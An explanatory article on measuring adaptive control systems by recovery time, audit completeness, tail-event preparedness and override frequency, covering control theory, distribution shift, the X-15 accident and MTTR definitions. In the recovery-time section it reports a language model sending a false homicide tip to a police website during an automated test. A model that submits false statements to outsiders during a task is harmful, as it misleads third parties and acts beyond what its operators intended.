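# Measuring adaptive control systems by recovery time, audit completeness, tail-event preparedness and override frequency

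## Adaptive control systems and the parts of an operating measure

An adaptive control system changes its own parameters or rules while it runs, in response to what it observes. It may control an aircraft in flight, a road junction or a pool of cloud servers. Engineers began to study such systems in the 1950s, largely for autopilots, and the idea has since spread to many kinds of software. Because a system may have changed since it was tested, operators need measures taken in service as well as test scores. Four such measures are how fast the system recovers after a failure, what share of its actions left a usable record, how ready it is for rare severe events, and how often people override it. All four draw on ideas from control engineering and statistics.

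### Feedback and adaptation

In a feedback loop, a sensor measures a process, a controller compares the measurement with a target and calculates a correction, an actuator applies it, and the sensor measures the result to start the cycle again. For example, if a gust pushes up the nose of an aircraft whose autopilot is holding it at a set angle, the controller moves the tail surfaces, reads the new angle and corrects again. The size of the correction for a given error depends on numbers called gains. In a conventional controller, the designers choose the gains beforehand.

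Those gains suit the aircraft as designed. If the tail loses part of its surface, the same command produces a weaker response, and corrections may become sluggish or start to oscillate. Adaptation adds a second loop around the first. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) defines this outer loop as one that measures the control system's performance, compares it with the performance the designers want, and adjusts the controller's parameters to reduce the difference.

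An early version from 1958, the MIT rule, fits on one line. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, give it as

$$\dot{\theta} = -k\,e(t)\,\nabla_{\theta}e(t)$$

Here θ is the adjustable parameter, e is the error, or the difference between the actual output and a reference output, k sets the speed of adjustment, and the last term is the rate at which e changes with θ. Apart from the constant k, the right-hand side is the negative slope of half the squared error, so θ moves in the direction that should shrink the error. Engineers soon found that the rule could make a system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged too far behind the measurement. Much of the field's later theory developed from work on that problem.

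A controller that only looks up stored gains by airspeed is a borderline case. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, excludes it because the designers worked out every table entry in advance and no feedback refines the entries in flight. Landau and colleagues call it "open-loop" adaptive control, but say it does not meet their full definition.

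NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System was a research project that aimed to rewrite an aircraft's control laws after damage in flight. The system does much more than look up values in a table. *Real-Time Stability and Control Derivative Extraction From F-15 Flight Data* (Smith, Moes and Morelli, 2003) describes a version that estimates how strongly the aircraft responds to each movement of its control surfaces. It compares the estimates with a reference model, passes the differences to a neural network that stores them by flight condition, and computes new gains from the corrected model. The estimator takes in measurements 40 times a second and fits the response by least squares over a moving window. It drops older data, which may come from a flight condition the aircraft has already left.

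Smith and colleagues ran the estimator on recorded flight data after landing and judged it good enough for use on board. However, ordinary operation does not always supply the data that adaptation needs. When a pilot flies the aircraft by hand, several surfaces move together, and the estimator cannot separate their effects. The engineers had to either fix half of the unknowns at reference values or command small, separate movements of each surface.

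When the adaptive system is software, the process it helps control may be a hospital. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates, when a child arrives, the chance that the child will need a bed. Adding up these chances gives a forecast of the day's demand, which bed managers could act on. The researchers replayed five years of records from Perth Children's Hospital and compared a model that never changed with versions retrained on newer data at intervals from a week to three years. The unchanging model's average daily error rose from 2.73 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024. With weekly retraining, the error fell from 2.47 to 1.78. Monthly retraining did almost as well over the whole period with a quarter of the computing. Because this was a simulation, managers' responses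 to the forecasts could not affect the data.

Retraining on a fixed schedule is a crude form of adaptation because it ignores how well the model is performing. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, came closer to the outer loop that Landau and colleagues describe. They studied models that predict complications after surgery in US veterans' hospitals, and used a drift detector to trigger updates only when predicted risks moved away from observed rates. The updates were recalibrations, which adjust the predicted probabilities to recent outcomes and leave the underlying model unchanged. Over ten years, the hospital readmission model was recalibrated six times and the death model twice.

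Adaptation also takes time. Landau and colleagues simulate a process whose natural frequency drops partway through, from 1 to 0.6 radians per second. A controller with fixed gains performs badly from then on. An adaptive controller recovers its performance after an interval that they call the adaptation transient. A third controller, with fixed gains designed for a wide range of conditions, performs acceptably throughout but responds slightly more slowly in normal running. The benefits of adaptation therefore have to make up for the performance lost during the transient, so an operator has good reason to measure how long it lasts.

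### Held-out accuracy and the ways operation changes

Held-out accuracy is the share of correct predictions on data drawn from the same source as the training data but set aside from training. Davis and colleagues trained their models on 70% of the surgical cases from 2013, tuned them on 10% and tested them on the remaining 20%. On the test cases, 68% of the readmission model's yes-or-no predictions were correct. That figure holds for 2020 only if the patients of 2020 resemble those of 2013 and the same facts about a patient still lead to the same outcome. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines *distribution shift*, the general name for a failure of either condition. Operation is *non-stationary* when the process, its inputs or the link between inputs and outcomes changes over time.

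In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the probability of each outcome given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-signal controller that reads the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic grows, its inputs include queues that were rare or absent in its training data.

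Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relationship between inputs and outcomes. At the same junction, a vehicle count that used to precede a quiet minute may now precede a jam because traffic arrives in a different pattern. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives a medical example in which a hospital revises a treatment protocol and patients with the same features now have different outcomes. A monitor that tracks only the inputs will miss the change if they look the same as before. The change appears in the outcomes, which may arrive weeks later.

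The literature also includes label shift, a change in how common each outcome is, but the definitions conflict. The healthcare paper holds P(X|Y) fixed, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. The traffic paper holds P(Y|X) fixed, so outcome rates can change only if the inputs do, and label shift becomes a by-product of covariate shift. The healthcare definition is more useful because it describes a separate kind of change. In practice these changes tend to occur together, as *Drift Happens* (2026) points out, and a remedy for one may fail against the mixture.

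A change can also affect only one subgroup, the case that *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) examines. If a subgroup makes up 10% of cases and its accuracy falls from 90% to 60% while everyone else's stays at 90%, overall accuracy falls only to 87%, which is easy to mistake for noise. Updating the whole model does not always fix this. Davis and colleagues found that when gaps between patient groups began to drift, updates aimed at overall performance closed the gap in some cases and widened it in others.

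### From a count to a measure

A count such as "twelve failures" becomes a measure only when an analyst adds an event definition, a numerator, a denominator, an observation window, a rule for unfinished cases and a baseline.

The event definition specifies what counts as one event. Davis and colleagues counted a death if it came within 30 days of the operation, whether in hospital or after discharge. If they had excluded deaths after discharge, they would have counted fewer deaths among the same patients. For a control system, the equivalent question is whether one fault that trips three alarms counts as one failure or three.

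The numerator is the number of events that meet the definition. The denominator is the exposure, the amount of operation in which the event could have happened, measured in hours, miles, decisions, or demands (occasions when a standby function has to work). The veterans' data cover about 1.74 million operations on 1.04 million patients, with 8.6 readmissions per 100 operations, or about 14 per 100 patients. Both rates are correct, but only the rate per operation estimates the risk of readmission after a single operation.

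The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Take two invented controllers that each failed 12 times in a year:

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the year | 12 | 12 |
| Operating hours | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Decisions | 4 million | 6 million |
| Failures per 1,000 hours | 1.5 | 6 |
| Failures per million decisions | 3 | 2 |

Controllers A and B fail equally often per year, but B fails four times as often as A per operating hour and less often per decision. Which rate to use depends on how the failures arise. Operating hours are the natural measure of exposure for failures caused by overheating hardware, while the number of decisions is more suitable when each decision carries a small chance of error. An analyst who picks the denominator after seeing the results can make either controller look good, so the definition should specify it before counting starts.

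The observation window is the period over which both events and exposure count. One window may contain several versions of an adaptive system. A readmission model recalibrated six times in ten years amounts to seven successive models, and a single rate for the decade averages over all of them. Wilkinson and colleagues note that nobody can predict an adaptive system's performance without knowing its learning history, so a dated log of parameter changes should accompany the count.

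Statisticians call a case censored if its end had not been observed when data collection stopped, as with an incident that is still open. Davis and colleagues excluded operations from the last quarter of 2023 so that every remaining patient had time for follow-up. If they had kept an operation from 20 December and recorded it as "no readmission" on 31 December, the final weeks would have looked safer than they were. Their cut-off was based on the date of the operation, so it excluded good and bad outcomes alike. Dropping only the incidents still open at year's end, by contrast, would make recovery look faster than it was, because long incidents are the most likely to still be open.

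The last part is the baseline, a system or period with similar exposure that serves as the comparison. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports a clear example from another version of the NASA system, which adjusts itself directly from errors without re-estimating a model. Pilots flew the same aircraft with the same simulated failure, first with adaptation off and then with it on. The test measured phase margin, roughly the extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. At the most severe failure flown under both conditions, the margin was 17.4 degrees without adaptation and 46.3 degrees with it. At the mildest setting, the margins were almost identical, at 47.3 and 47.1 degrees. The benefit depended on the severity of the failure, which the results with adaptation alone could not have shown. The network's internal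 weights kept changing as the pilots manoeuvred, so the margins apply to the controller as it was during those tests.

*A Score Is Not a Policy* (2026) warns that a system can look adaptive without improving outcomes, and recommends comparing it with strong baselines that use the same amount of computing. The simplest baseline sometimes performs best. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang found that correcting a single number in the score was more reliable than refitting all of it when recent outcomes were few and the error was roughly uniform.

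### The four measures

Recovery time is the time from a failure until the system performs as required again, though standards differ on when that point is reached. Audit completeness is the share of consequential actions that have a full, attributable and unaltered record. Tail-event preparedness is the demonstrated ability to stay within safe limits, or reach a safe state, during a rare event with far worse consequences than an ordinary error. Override frequency is the number of times, per unit of exposure, that a person or an independent safeguard replaces or stops what the system was doing.

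These measures developed separately. Recovery time comes from dependability engineering. Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, applies it to groups of AI agents built on language models, measuring how long they take to detect that their reasoning has drifted and to recover. *A Framework for Evaluating Quality-Driven Self-Adaptive Software Systems*, by Villegas, Müller and colleagues (2011), lists nine properties of the adaptation process. They include settling time, also called recovery time, but none concerns audit records or human overrides. *Quality Management for AI-Generated Self-Adaptive Resource Controllers* (2025), a catalogue for controllers built with machine learning, focuses on performance, robustness, fairness, explainability and sustainability.

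Formal standards partly cover the four measures. International standard 25045 (ISO/IEC, 2010) tests recovery by injecting disturbances and scoring how well a system resolves them without human help, which links recovery to overrides. A draft of standard 25023 (ISO/IEC, 2026) lists measures of both recoverability and accountability. No standard appears to set out all four measures together, so their definitions have to come from the separate fields that use them.

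## Why held-out accuracy says little about changing operation

Held-out accuracy is an average over a fixed set of cases. A change in conditions can make that average out of date. Even when conditions stay the same, it leaves out the order in which errors occur, their consequences, how the system's actions affect its later inputs, the delay between a decision and its execution, and the people who correct mistakes.

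### The order and cost of errors

Two hypothetical controllers, C and D, each make one decision an hour for a year, or 8,760 decisions, with 98% accuracy. Each makes about 175 errors. Controller C makes them at random times, on average one every 50 hours. Controller D makes none until the process changes, and then gets every decision wrong for 175 hours in a row, slightly more than a week.

Suppose each controller runs the pumps for a water tank that holds six hours' supply, and each error leaves the pumps off for an hour. Under controller C, the water level drops after an error and then recovers. If C's errors are independent, three in a row should happen about once in 14 years, and six in a row almost never. Under controller D, the tank runs dry after six hours and customers have no water for the next 169 hours.

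Accuracy also predicts C's future performance much better than D's. The usual formula for sampling error puts C's underlying accuracy between 97.7% and 98.3%. That formula treats each decision as independent, but D's errors all come from one event. D could score 100% next year if no such week occurs, or 96% if two do. Monthly figures would show this problem, since D scores about 76% in its bad month and 100% in the other eleven.

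Accuracy also counts every error equally. If a false alarm costs $100 and a missed fault costs $10,000, a year with 170 false alarms and 5 missed faults costs $67,000, while a year with 125 false alarms and 50 missed faults costs $512,500, although both have 175 errors. An analyst can weight the errors by cost, but the weights may need to change during operation. For example, being three beds short is a bigger problem for a hospital during an outbreak than in a quiet week.

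### Feedback and the Rohrs counterexample

In a feedback loop, unlike in a held-out test, an error at one step can affect the next. A controller that opens a valve too far changes the level that its sensor reads a moment later, and if the controller is adaptive, that reading may also change its parameters. Control engineers therefore ask whether a loop is stable, meaning that disturbances die away instead of growing, which average error does not measure.

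By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive laws were stable, provided that the designer knew certain facts about the structure of the process. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that no designer knows them exactly. Every physical process has some fast behaviour that the model omits, and every process meets disturbances that nobody measures, such as hum from the mains supply. Their example, now known as the Rohrs counterexample, has this process:

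$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

Here s is the variable engineers use to describe how a process responds at different frequencies. The designer's model contains only the left-hand factor, a simple lag. The unmodelled right-hand factor is close to 1 for slow signals, so slow tests hardly reveal it.

The adaptive law changes each parameter at a rate proportional to the tracking error multiplied by another signal in the loop. Trouble starts when a disturbance makes both oscillate at the same frequency. If the signal is b + c sin ωt and the error is a sin(ωt + φ), the parameter k follows

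$$k(t) = k(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,c\,\cos(\varphi)\,t + \text{bounded terms}$$

The middle term grows for as long as the disturbance lasts, unless cos φ is zero. No setting of the parameter removes the error completely, so the adjustment never stops, which engineers call parameter drift.

In one simulation, Rohrs and colleagues held the command constant and added a sinusoidal disturbance to the output. The output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, but one parameter kept drifting until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect, but it had to be much larger to cause instability in a similar time. Making the disturbance smaller only postpones the failure. The time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance left in the output, so halving that remainder quadruples the time. Measuring the output while the oscillation looked steady would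 have shown a steady error and no warning. A log of parameter changes would have shown the drift, which is another reason to keep one.

In the simulations, the system could also fail faster, without any disturbance. When the command oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, the loop lagged by half a cycle, so its corrections reinforced the error and the system became unstable. The system stayed stable at 8 radians per second, so the controller would have passed a test set made up of slower commands.

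Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the adaptive algorithms of the time were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. Later designs dealt with much of the problem. Campbell, Kaneshige and colleagues, in *Implementation and Evaluation of Multiple Adaptive Control Technologies*, explain that designers must put external limits on the parameters to prevent drift and bursting, which is sudden oscillation after a calm period. They usually do this with a projection operator, which stops a parameter at its limit. A newer design, L1 adaptive control, filters the adaptive signal before using it. Gregory and Valavani took part in flight tests that recreated the conditions of the counterexample on a small unmanned aircraft, and the L1 controller stayed stable. The counterexample is therefore a poor guide to today's adaptive controllers in general, but it still proves that a loop can be heading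 toward instability while its output is steady.

### The 1967 X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. The controller filtered its own output to pick out the frequencies at which instability was likely to appear. If the oscillation at those frequencies exceeded a threshold, the controller lowered the gains; otherwise it raised them. The gains therefore stayed as high as stability allowed, which gave the pilot a quick response at every speed and altitude. Pilots generally rated this aircraft as good as or better than the two with fixed gains.

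The drawback was a small stability margin. According to *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025), the system operated at the edge of instability and often went into limit cycles, in which the control surfaces swing back and forth without settling.

On 15 November 1967, US Air Force Major Michael Adams took the aircraft on its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the sequence of events. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an onboard experiment disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and instruments. The aircraft slowly yawed away from its heading, and just under four minutes after launch he reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin 29 seconds later in an inverted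 dive. After another seven seconds, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle and drove the control surfaces to their limits at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that the loads from the limit cycle destroyed the aircraft. Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the flight in simulation, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. Their model reproduced the drift in heading, the dive and the limit cycle, but not the pilot's recovery from the spin. A modern adaptive controller survived the same simulated failure, and they infer that all of the X-15's flights would have been safe with it. That inference goes too far, because the 80% loss is their own assumption and a better control law would not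 have given the pilot reliable instruments.

People also had several chances to change the outcome. Ground controllers had seen erratic data since the first minute but kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. Barshi and colleagues judge that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted the mission. They also think that Adams, under an extremely high workload, forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle. Lorenzo and colleagues recount an earlier flight, in 1962, when an automatic mode of the MH-96 opposed Neil Armstrong's command as he tried to push the nose down. An accuracy score from recorded flight data would not measure any of these interactions.

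The X-15 accident was still the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control when *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reviewed it. That record is weak evidence of safety, because very few crewed vehicles had flown with such systems.

### Stability metrics and certification

Designers of a conventional flight controller win approval by showing that it has enough stability in reserve. One measure of this reserve is the phase margin, which a US military specification typically requires to be 45 degrees. The calculation assumes a linear controller with constant gains. An adaptive controller multiplies signals by parameters that depend on earlier signals, so the calculation does not apply. Stepanyan, Krishnakumar and colleagues say in *Stability and Performance Metrics for Adaptive Flight Control*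 that existing verification metrics do not apply to adaptive controllers.

Four decades after the X-15 accident, the NASA paper *Bounded Linear Stability Margin Analysis of Nonlinear Hybrid Adaptive Control*, by Nguyen and Boskovic, still called the lack of stability metrics "a major challenge to certifying adaptive control for safety-critical systems". Without an agreed stability margin, a manufacturer has no number to show a regulator, however well the controller performs in tests.

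Their proposed remedy is to approximate the adaptive system by a linear one over a short time window and calculate the margin for that window. They tried it on a simulated airliner with a quarter of its left wing missing. Faster adaptation reduced the tracking error, but as the adaptive gain rose from 10 to 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the estimated phase margin fell from 64.1 degrees to 53.3, 24.6 and 8.12. The highest gain that kept the required 45 degrees was 212.

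Bakhtiari-Nejad, Nguyen and Krishnakumar, in *Adjustment of Adaptive Gain with Bounded Linear Stability Analysis*, recalculated the gain every 0.65 seconds to hold the margin at 45 degrees. When they added a delay between the controller and the simulated aircraft, the system became unstable at 0.07 seconds with a fixed gain of 1,000, but remained stable up to 0.22 seconds with the adjusted gain. The adjusted gain controlled pitch nearly as well as the fixed gain but increased errors in roll and yaw. A ranking by tracking error would therefore favour the fixed gain, even though it tolerated only about a third as much delay. Campbell and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning seven adaptive controllers to the same time-delay requirement before comparing them.

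### Approvals that expire before use

Delays can be much longer in software, especially if a language model has to approve an action before it takes effect. With a two-second delay and a quarter-second control cycle, the system runs eight cycles between the observation and the action. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measures how often an approval that was right when given is wrong by the time the system acts on it.

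The researchers used five simulated self-adaptive systems, each with a simple rule for what is acceptable. For example, packet loss in DeltaIoT, a wireless sensor network, must not exceed 10%. A deterministic program checked each proposed action against the current state and approved it if it met the rule. The researchers then checked the same action against the state recorded eight steps later. Because the checking program also supplied the approvals, every approval was correct by definition when given.

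| System | Task | Approvals invalid after eight steps | With an expiry rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | Wireless network settings | 24.0% | 0% |
| SimTune | Tuning a cloud simulator | 24.7% | 0% |
| mRUBiS | Repairing an online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| SWITCH | Choosing an image-recognition model | 6.8% | 0% |
| Simdex | Assigning computing jobs | 3.4% | 0.6% |

An approver with 100% accuracy would thus have wrongly authorised up to a quarter of its actions. Faster checking does not always help. Across all proposed actions, including rejected ones, the verdict in DeltaIoT and SimTune had already changed in nearly half of cases after a single step. In mRUBiS the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so a shorter delay would help considerably there.

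The expiry rule in the table divides the distance to the limit by the recent average change per step. If packet loss stands at 6% and has been moving by one percentage point a step, the 10% limit is about four steps away. An approval due for use in eight steps is too old, so the system takes a fallback action instead. Because the rule relies on recent movement, it can fail when packet loss jumps suddenly.

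A system can lower its expiry rate by blocking more actions, so the rate should be reported with a measure of performance. Shraga and colleagues compared both measures only for DeltaIoT. The expiry rule kept the average reward at −960, the same as with no rule. A simpler rule based only on distance to the limit also eliminated expired approvals but lowered the reward to −1,050, and a fixed deadline lowered it to −1,200.

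The researchers also tested four small language models as approvers on DeltaIoT. Between 11.5% and 36.8% of the models' approvals were invalid eight steps later. Those figures include both wrong judgements and expired ones. Better models would make fewer wrong judgements, but the deterministic checker's results show that approvals would still expire. The study is limited because it compared each action with a recorded future. In a real loop, delaying or blocking an action would have changed that future.

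### Accurate scores and useful decisions

A system can also predict well and still make poor decisions about when to adapt. *A Score Is Not a Policy* examines a small puzzle-solving model that works in eight passes. A manager component sets a direction for a worker component and can replace it between passes. The study compares learned timing, in which the manager uses the model's internal state to decide when to replace the direction, with fixed schedules that always replace it after the same pass. The experiment froze each trained model and changed only the timing. The learned managers averaged about two directions per puzzle, including the initial one, and the fixed schedules used exactly two.

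In three training runs, learned timing scored 2.05, 0.34 and 0.06 percentage points below the best fixed schedule. In the run with the largest gap, the manager replaced the direction after pass 2 on 99.2% of puzzles, so its timing was almost a fixed schedule, and it performed poorly. In the run with the 0.34-point gap, the manager used many different schedules, but this variety did not improve its results. The comparison slightly favours the fixed schedules because the best of several tried on the same puzzles will be partly lucky, so the 0.06-point gap is best treated as a tie.

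For the run with the largest gap, the study also trained a separate predictor to judge whether replacing the direction would help over the next two steps. It was right on 95.6% of held-out decisions, but replacement was the correct choice in only 12 of the 114, so a rule that never replaced the direction would have scored 89.5%. All 12 came after pass 2, so a predictor could do well using only the pass number. The two-step target was also misleading. Some replacements after pass 2 were correct by that target, but waiting until pass 4 raised accuracy on the final answers from 46.7% to 48.75% with no retraining.

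The last experiment measured how much adapting the schedule could improve accuracy. On a slightly different accuracy measure, choosing the schedule at random gave 51.79%, the best fixed schedule 52.12%, and a perfect choice for each puzzle, made with knowledge of the answers, 52.26%. Ideal adaptation therefore added only 0.14 percentage points to the best fixed schedule. The experiment used one small model on one kind of puzzle, and adaptation could help more on a task with more variation. Operators of other systems can use the same method to estimate the most that adaptation could add before building it.

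### Where accuracy is enough, and what online measures repair

Held-out accuracy works well for some jobs, such as reading postcodes on letters. Misreading one letter has no effect on the next, and most mistakes do about the same harm. If the mix of handwriting is stable and errors are independent, a machine with 98% accuracy will misread about 175 of 8,760 letters, and usually between 149 and 201. A manager can plan staffing from that estimate. Even for a controller in a changing process, a held-out test is an easy way to reject a model that cannot handle familiar conditions.

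When conditions change, test-then-train accuracy is better. The system predicts each new case before learning from it, and the evaluator scores the prediction once the outcome is known. Every case therefore serves as test data first, and the score belongs to the system as it was at that moment. Over the latest w cases, the accuracy is

$$A_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

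where ŷ is the prediction, y is the outcome, and the bracketed term is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. With a window of 168 hours, controller C stays near 98% all year, while controller D falls from 100% to zero within a week. An average over the whole year to date would hide much of that fall, so the window matters.

An evaluator can't compute the accuracy score until the outcomes are known, so for hospital readmissions within 30 days, the score lags by a month. A useless system can also score well. If the right decision changes once a day and the system decides hourly, repeating the last correct answer gives about 96% accuracy, so the evaluator should include that rule as a baseline.

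Dynamic regret replaces right-or-wrong scoring with losses, which can reflect unequal costs. It compares the system's total loss with that of the best action at each moment:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_a \ell_t(a)$$

Here a_t is the action taken at time t, and ℓ_t(a) is the loss from action a at time t. Static regret compares the system with the best single action for the whole period. Suppose one heater setting is right for 50 hours and another for the next 50, and each hour at the wrong setting adds a loss of 1. A controller that never changes the setting loses 50. The best single setting also loses 50, so the controller's static regret is zero, but its dynamic regret is 50. A controller that switches five hours late has a dynamic regret of 5, because dynamic regret includes the loss from adapting slowly.

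Dynamic regret still does not distinguish controllers C and D, because both have a regret of 175 if every error has a loss of 1 and every right decision a loss of 0. Calculating it also requires the losses from actions the system did not take, which operators can rarely observe outside a simulation. In a feedback loop the comparison becomes doubtful, because a better action in the morning would have changed the situation in the afternoon, but the formula keeps the afternoon's losses as they were.

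Neither measure separates the system's work from that of the people around it. If an operator reverses a bad decision before it does harm, the log may show a good outcome, which improves the system's score. If the log does not record who acted, nobody can correct the score later. Both measures also cover only what happened during the period, and some severe failures are too rare to appear in any practical trial.

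## Recovery time: when the clock starts and stops

A recovery has several stages, and its length depends on which of them the clock covers. Suppose an adaptive controller sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks. One night a dirty sensor starts to read low, so the controller learns to add too much chlorine. The incident, which is invented, runs as follows:

| Time | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|
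| 02:00 | Chlorine rises above the permitted limit | Onset |
| 02:40 | An alarm reaches the control room | Detection |
| 03:10 | An engineer starts work | |
| 03:40 | The engineer finds the dirty sensor | Diagnosis |
| 04:00 | The engineer connects a spare sensor and restores the previous day's parameters | Intervention |
| 04:30 | Chlorine falls back below the limit | Return within limits |
| 05:30 | Chlorine has stayed below the limit for an hour | Confirmed stable return |
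| 11:00 | Staff clean the old sensor and close the incident | |

The sensor was dirty before 02:00, but the plant still met its limit, so the fault came before the failure. Separating the stages shows where time could be saved. A more sensitive alarm could shorten the first 40 minutes and an engineer on site could remove the next 30, but a faster repair would not shorten the half hour the water takes to clear.

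### Five readings of MTTR

The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes its standard vocabulary for engineers online as Electropedia. Electropedia defines *time to restoration* (2015) as the interval from failure to restoration. If nobody can establish when the failure occurred, the clock starts at detection. A chart in Electropedia's entry for *fault detection time* (2024) divides the interval into detection, administrative delay and corrective maintenance. Corrective maintenance includes logistic and technical delays as well as locating, diagnosing and correcting the fault and checking the result.

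Electropedia's *mean time to restoration* (2015) covers the average over many incidents. It gives MTTR as the preferred abbreviation and lists "mean time to repair" and "mean time to recovery" as deprecated synonyms. A note that the editors deleted in 2024 explained that the 1990 edition had wrongly treated recovery and restoration as synonyms.

Repair has a separate term, Electropedia's *mean repair time* (2015), abbreviated MRT. The abbreviation has a second meaning in IADC Lexicon's *Mean Time to Restoration*, a drilling-industry glossary entry that reproduces a definition from ISO/TR 12489, a technical report on safety systems. That definition divides the time to restoration into the time to detect the failure, the wait before repair, the repair itself, and the time before the equipment can go back into operation. MRT covers the last three, so it includes the wait for an engineer. At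 the waterworks, 40 minutes of detection plus an MRT of 110 minutes give a time to restoration of 150 minutes.

With only one incident, the mean is the length of that incident. People use the letters MTTR for all of these intervals:

| Reading of MTTR | Clock starts | Clock stops | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration | 02:00, failure | 04:30, back within the limit | 150 |
| Recovery, counted from the alarm | 02:40, detection | 04:30, back within the limit | 110 |
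| Repair, hands-on work only | 03:10, work starts | 04:00, intervention | 50 |
| Recovery, counted to confirmation | 02:00, failure | 05:30, confirmed stable | 210 |
| Resolution | 02:40, detection | 11:00, incident closed | 500 |

The longest reading is ten times the shortest. A plant that switched from the first to the third would cut its reported MTTR by two-thirds without recovering any faster.

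The standard definition leaves some doubt about when to stop the clock. Electropedia's *restoration* (2015) defines restoration as the event at which the system returns to its working state, but a revision still in preparation calls it an "activity" in which this happens. Because an activity, unlike an event, has a separate beginning and end, anyone who adopts the new wording should specify that the clock stops at the end.

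### What a clock that starts at detection leaves out

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, stopped the automated testing process behind it, and told the police on 7 October. The same recovery clocks apply to a language model whose parameters stay fixed during a test, although it is not an adaptive control system.

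If the clock stops when Anthropic halted the test, recovery appears almost immediate when measured from detection, but took 72 days when measured from the moment the model sent the tip. The police did not hear about the tip for another nine days. Electropedia's allowance for starting at detection would not apply here, because Anthropic could date the submission to the minute.

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the police called the delay of about two months "unacceptable". The delay is a poor measure of the harm, since the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. It does show how long the test remained in use while a failure of a known kind went undiscovered. The model was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything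 destructive, but not submitting forms. A count of broken instructions might therefore omit the tip, while a count of false statements to outsiders would include it.

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records. If neither Anthropic nor the police had found it, it would never have entered an average recovery time. So an organisation that starts searching its old logs may find incidents that went unnoticed for months, which will raise its mean recovery time even if its systems fail no more often than before.

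If the exact time of failure is unknown, an operator can still give a range for the recovery time. Suppose the waterworks had no continuous record, but a laboratory sample at 01:30 was normal. The failure then happened between 01:30 and the alarm at 02:40, so restoration took between 110 and 180 minutes. Reporting only the 110 minutes would assume that the alarm went off as soon as the failure happened.

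### From recovery time to availability

Availability is the probability that a system is working when someone needs it, or, over a long period, the share of time for which it works. Electropedia defines it with two states, up and down. To derive the usual formula, suppose that a working system fails at a constant rate λ and a failed one returns to service at a constant rate μ. If A is the probability that the system is up, then

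$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\lambda A + \mu(1-A)$$

The first term is the loss through failures and the second is the gain through restorations. In the steady state the two balance, so A = μ/(λ + μ). The mean up time between failures, MTBF, is 1/λ, and the mean time to restoration is 1/μ. Substituting these gives

$$A = \frac{\text{MTBF}}{\text{MTBF}+\text{MTTR}}$$

Here MTBF excludes the time spent down. Electropedia's *steady state unavailability* (2024) gives the matching ratio for down time and limits it to "certain conditions". POSC Caesar's *Unavailability (Steady State)*, from an industrial data dictionary, gives constant failure and repair rates as an example of these. Constant rates are sufficient but stricter than necessary, because the availability ratio also gives the long-run share of time in service when up and down periods vary in length, as long as their averages are stable.

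Availability measured over a short period can differ considerably from the long-run figure. In an example from Quanterion's *Availability and Operational Readiness* (2023), a product with an MTBF of 100 hours and an MTTR of half an hour has an availability of 99.5%. If it fails once in the first 25 hours and takes an hour to fix, it has been available for only 96% of that time. After another 25 hours without a failure, the figure is 98%. This is consistent with the formula. At these rates, the probability that the product is up settles near 99.5% within a few hours, but a one-hour repair still takes up 4% of a 25-hour window.

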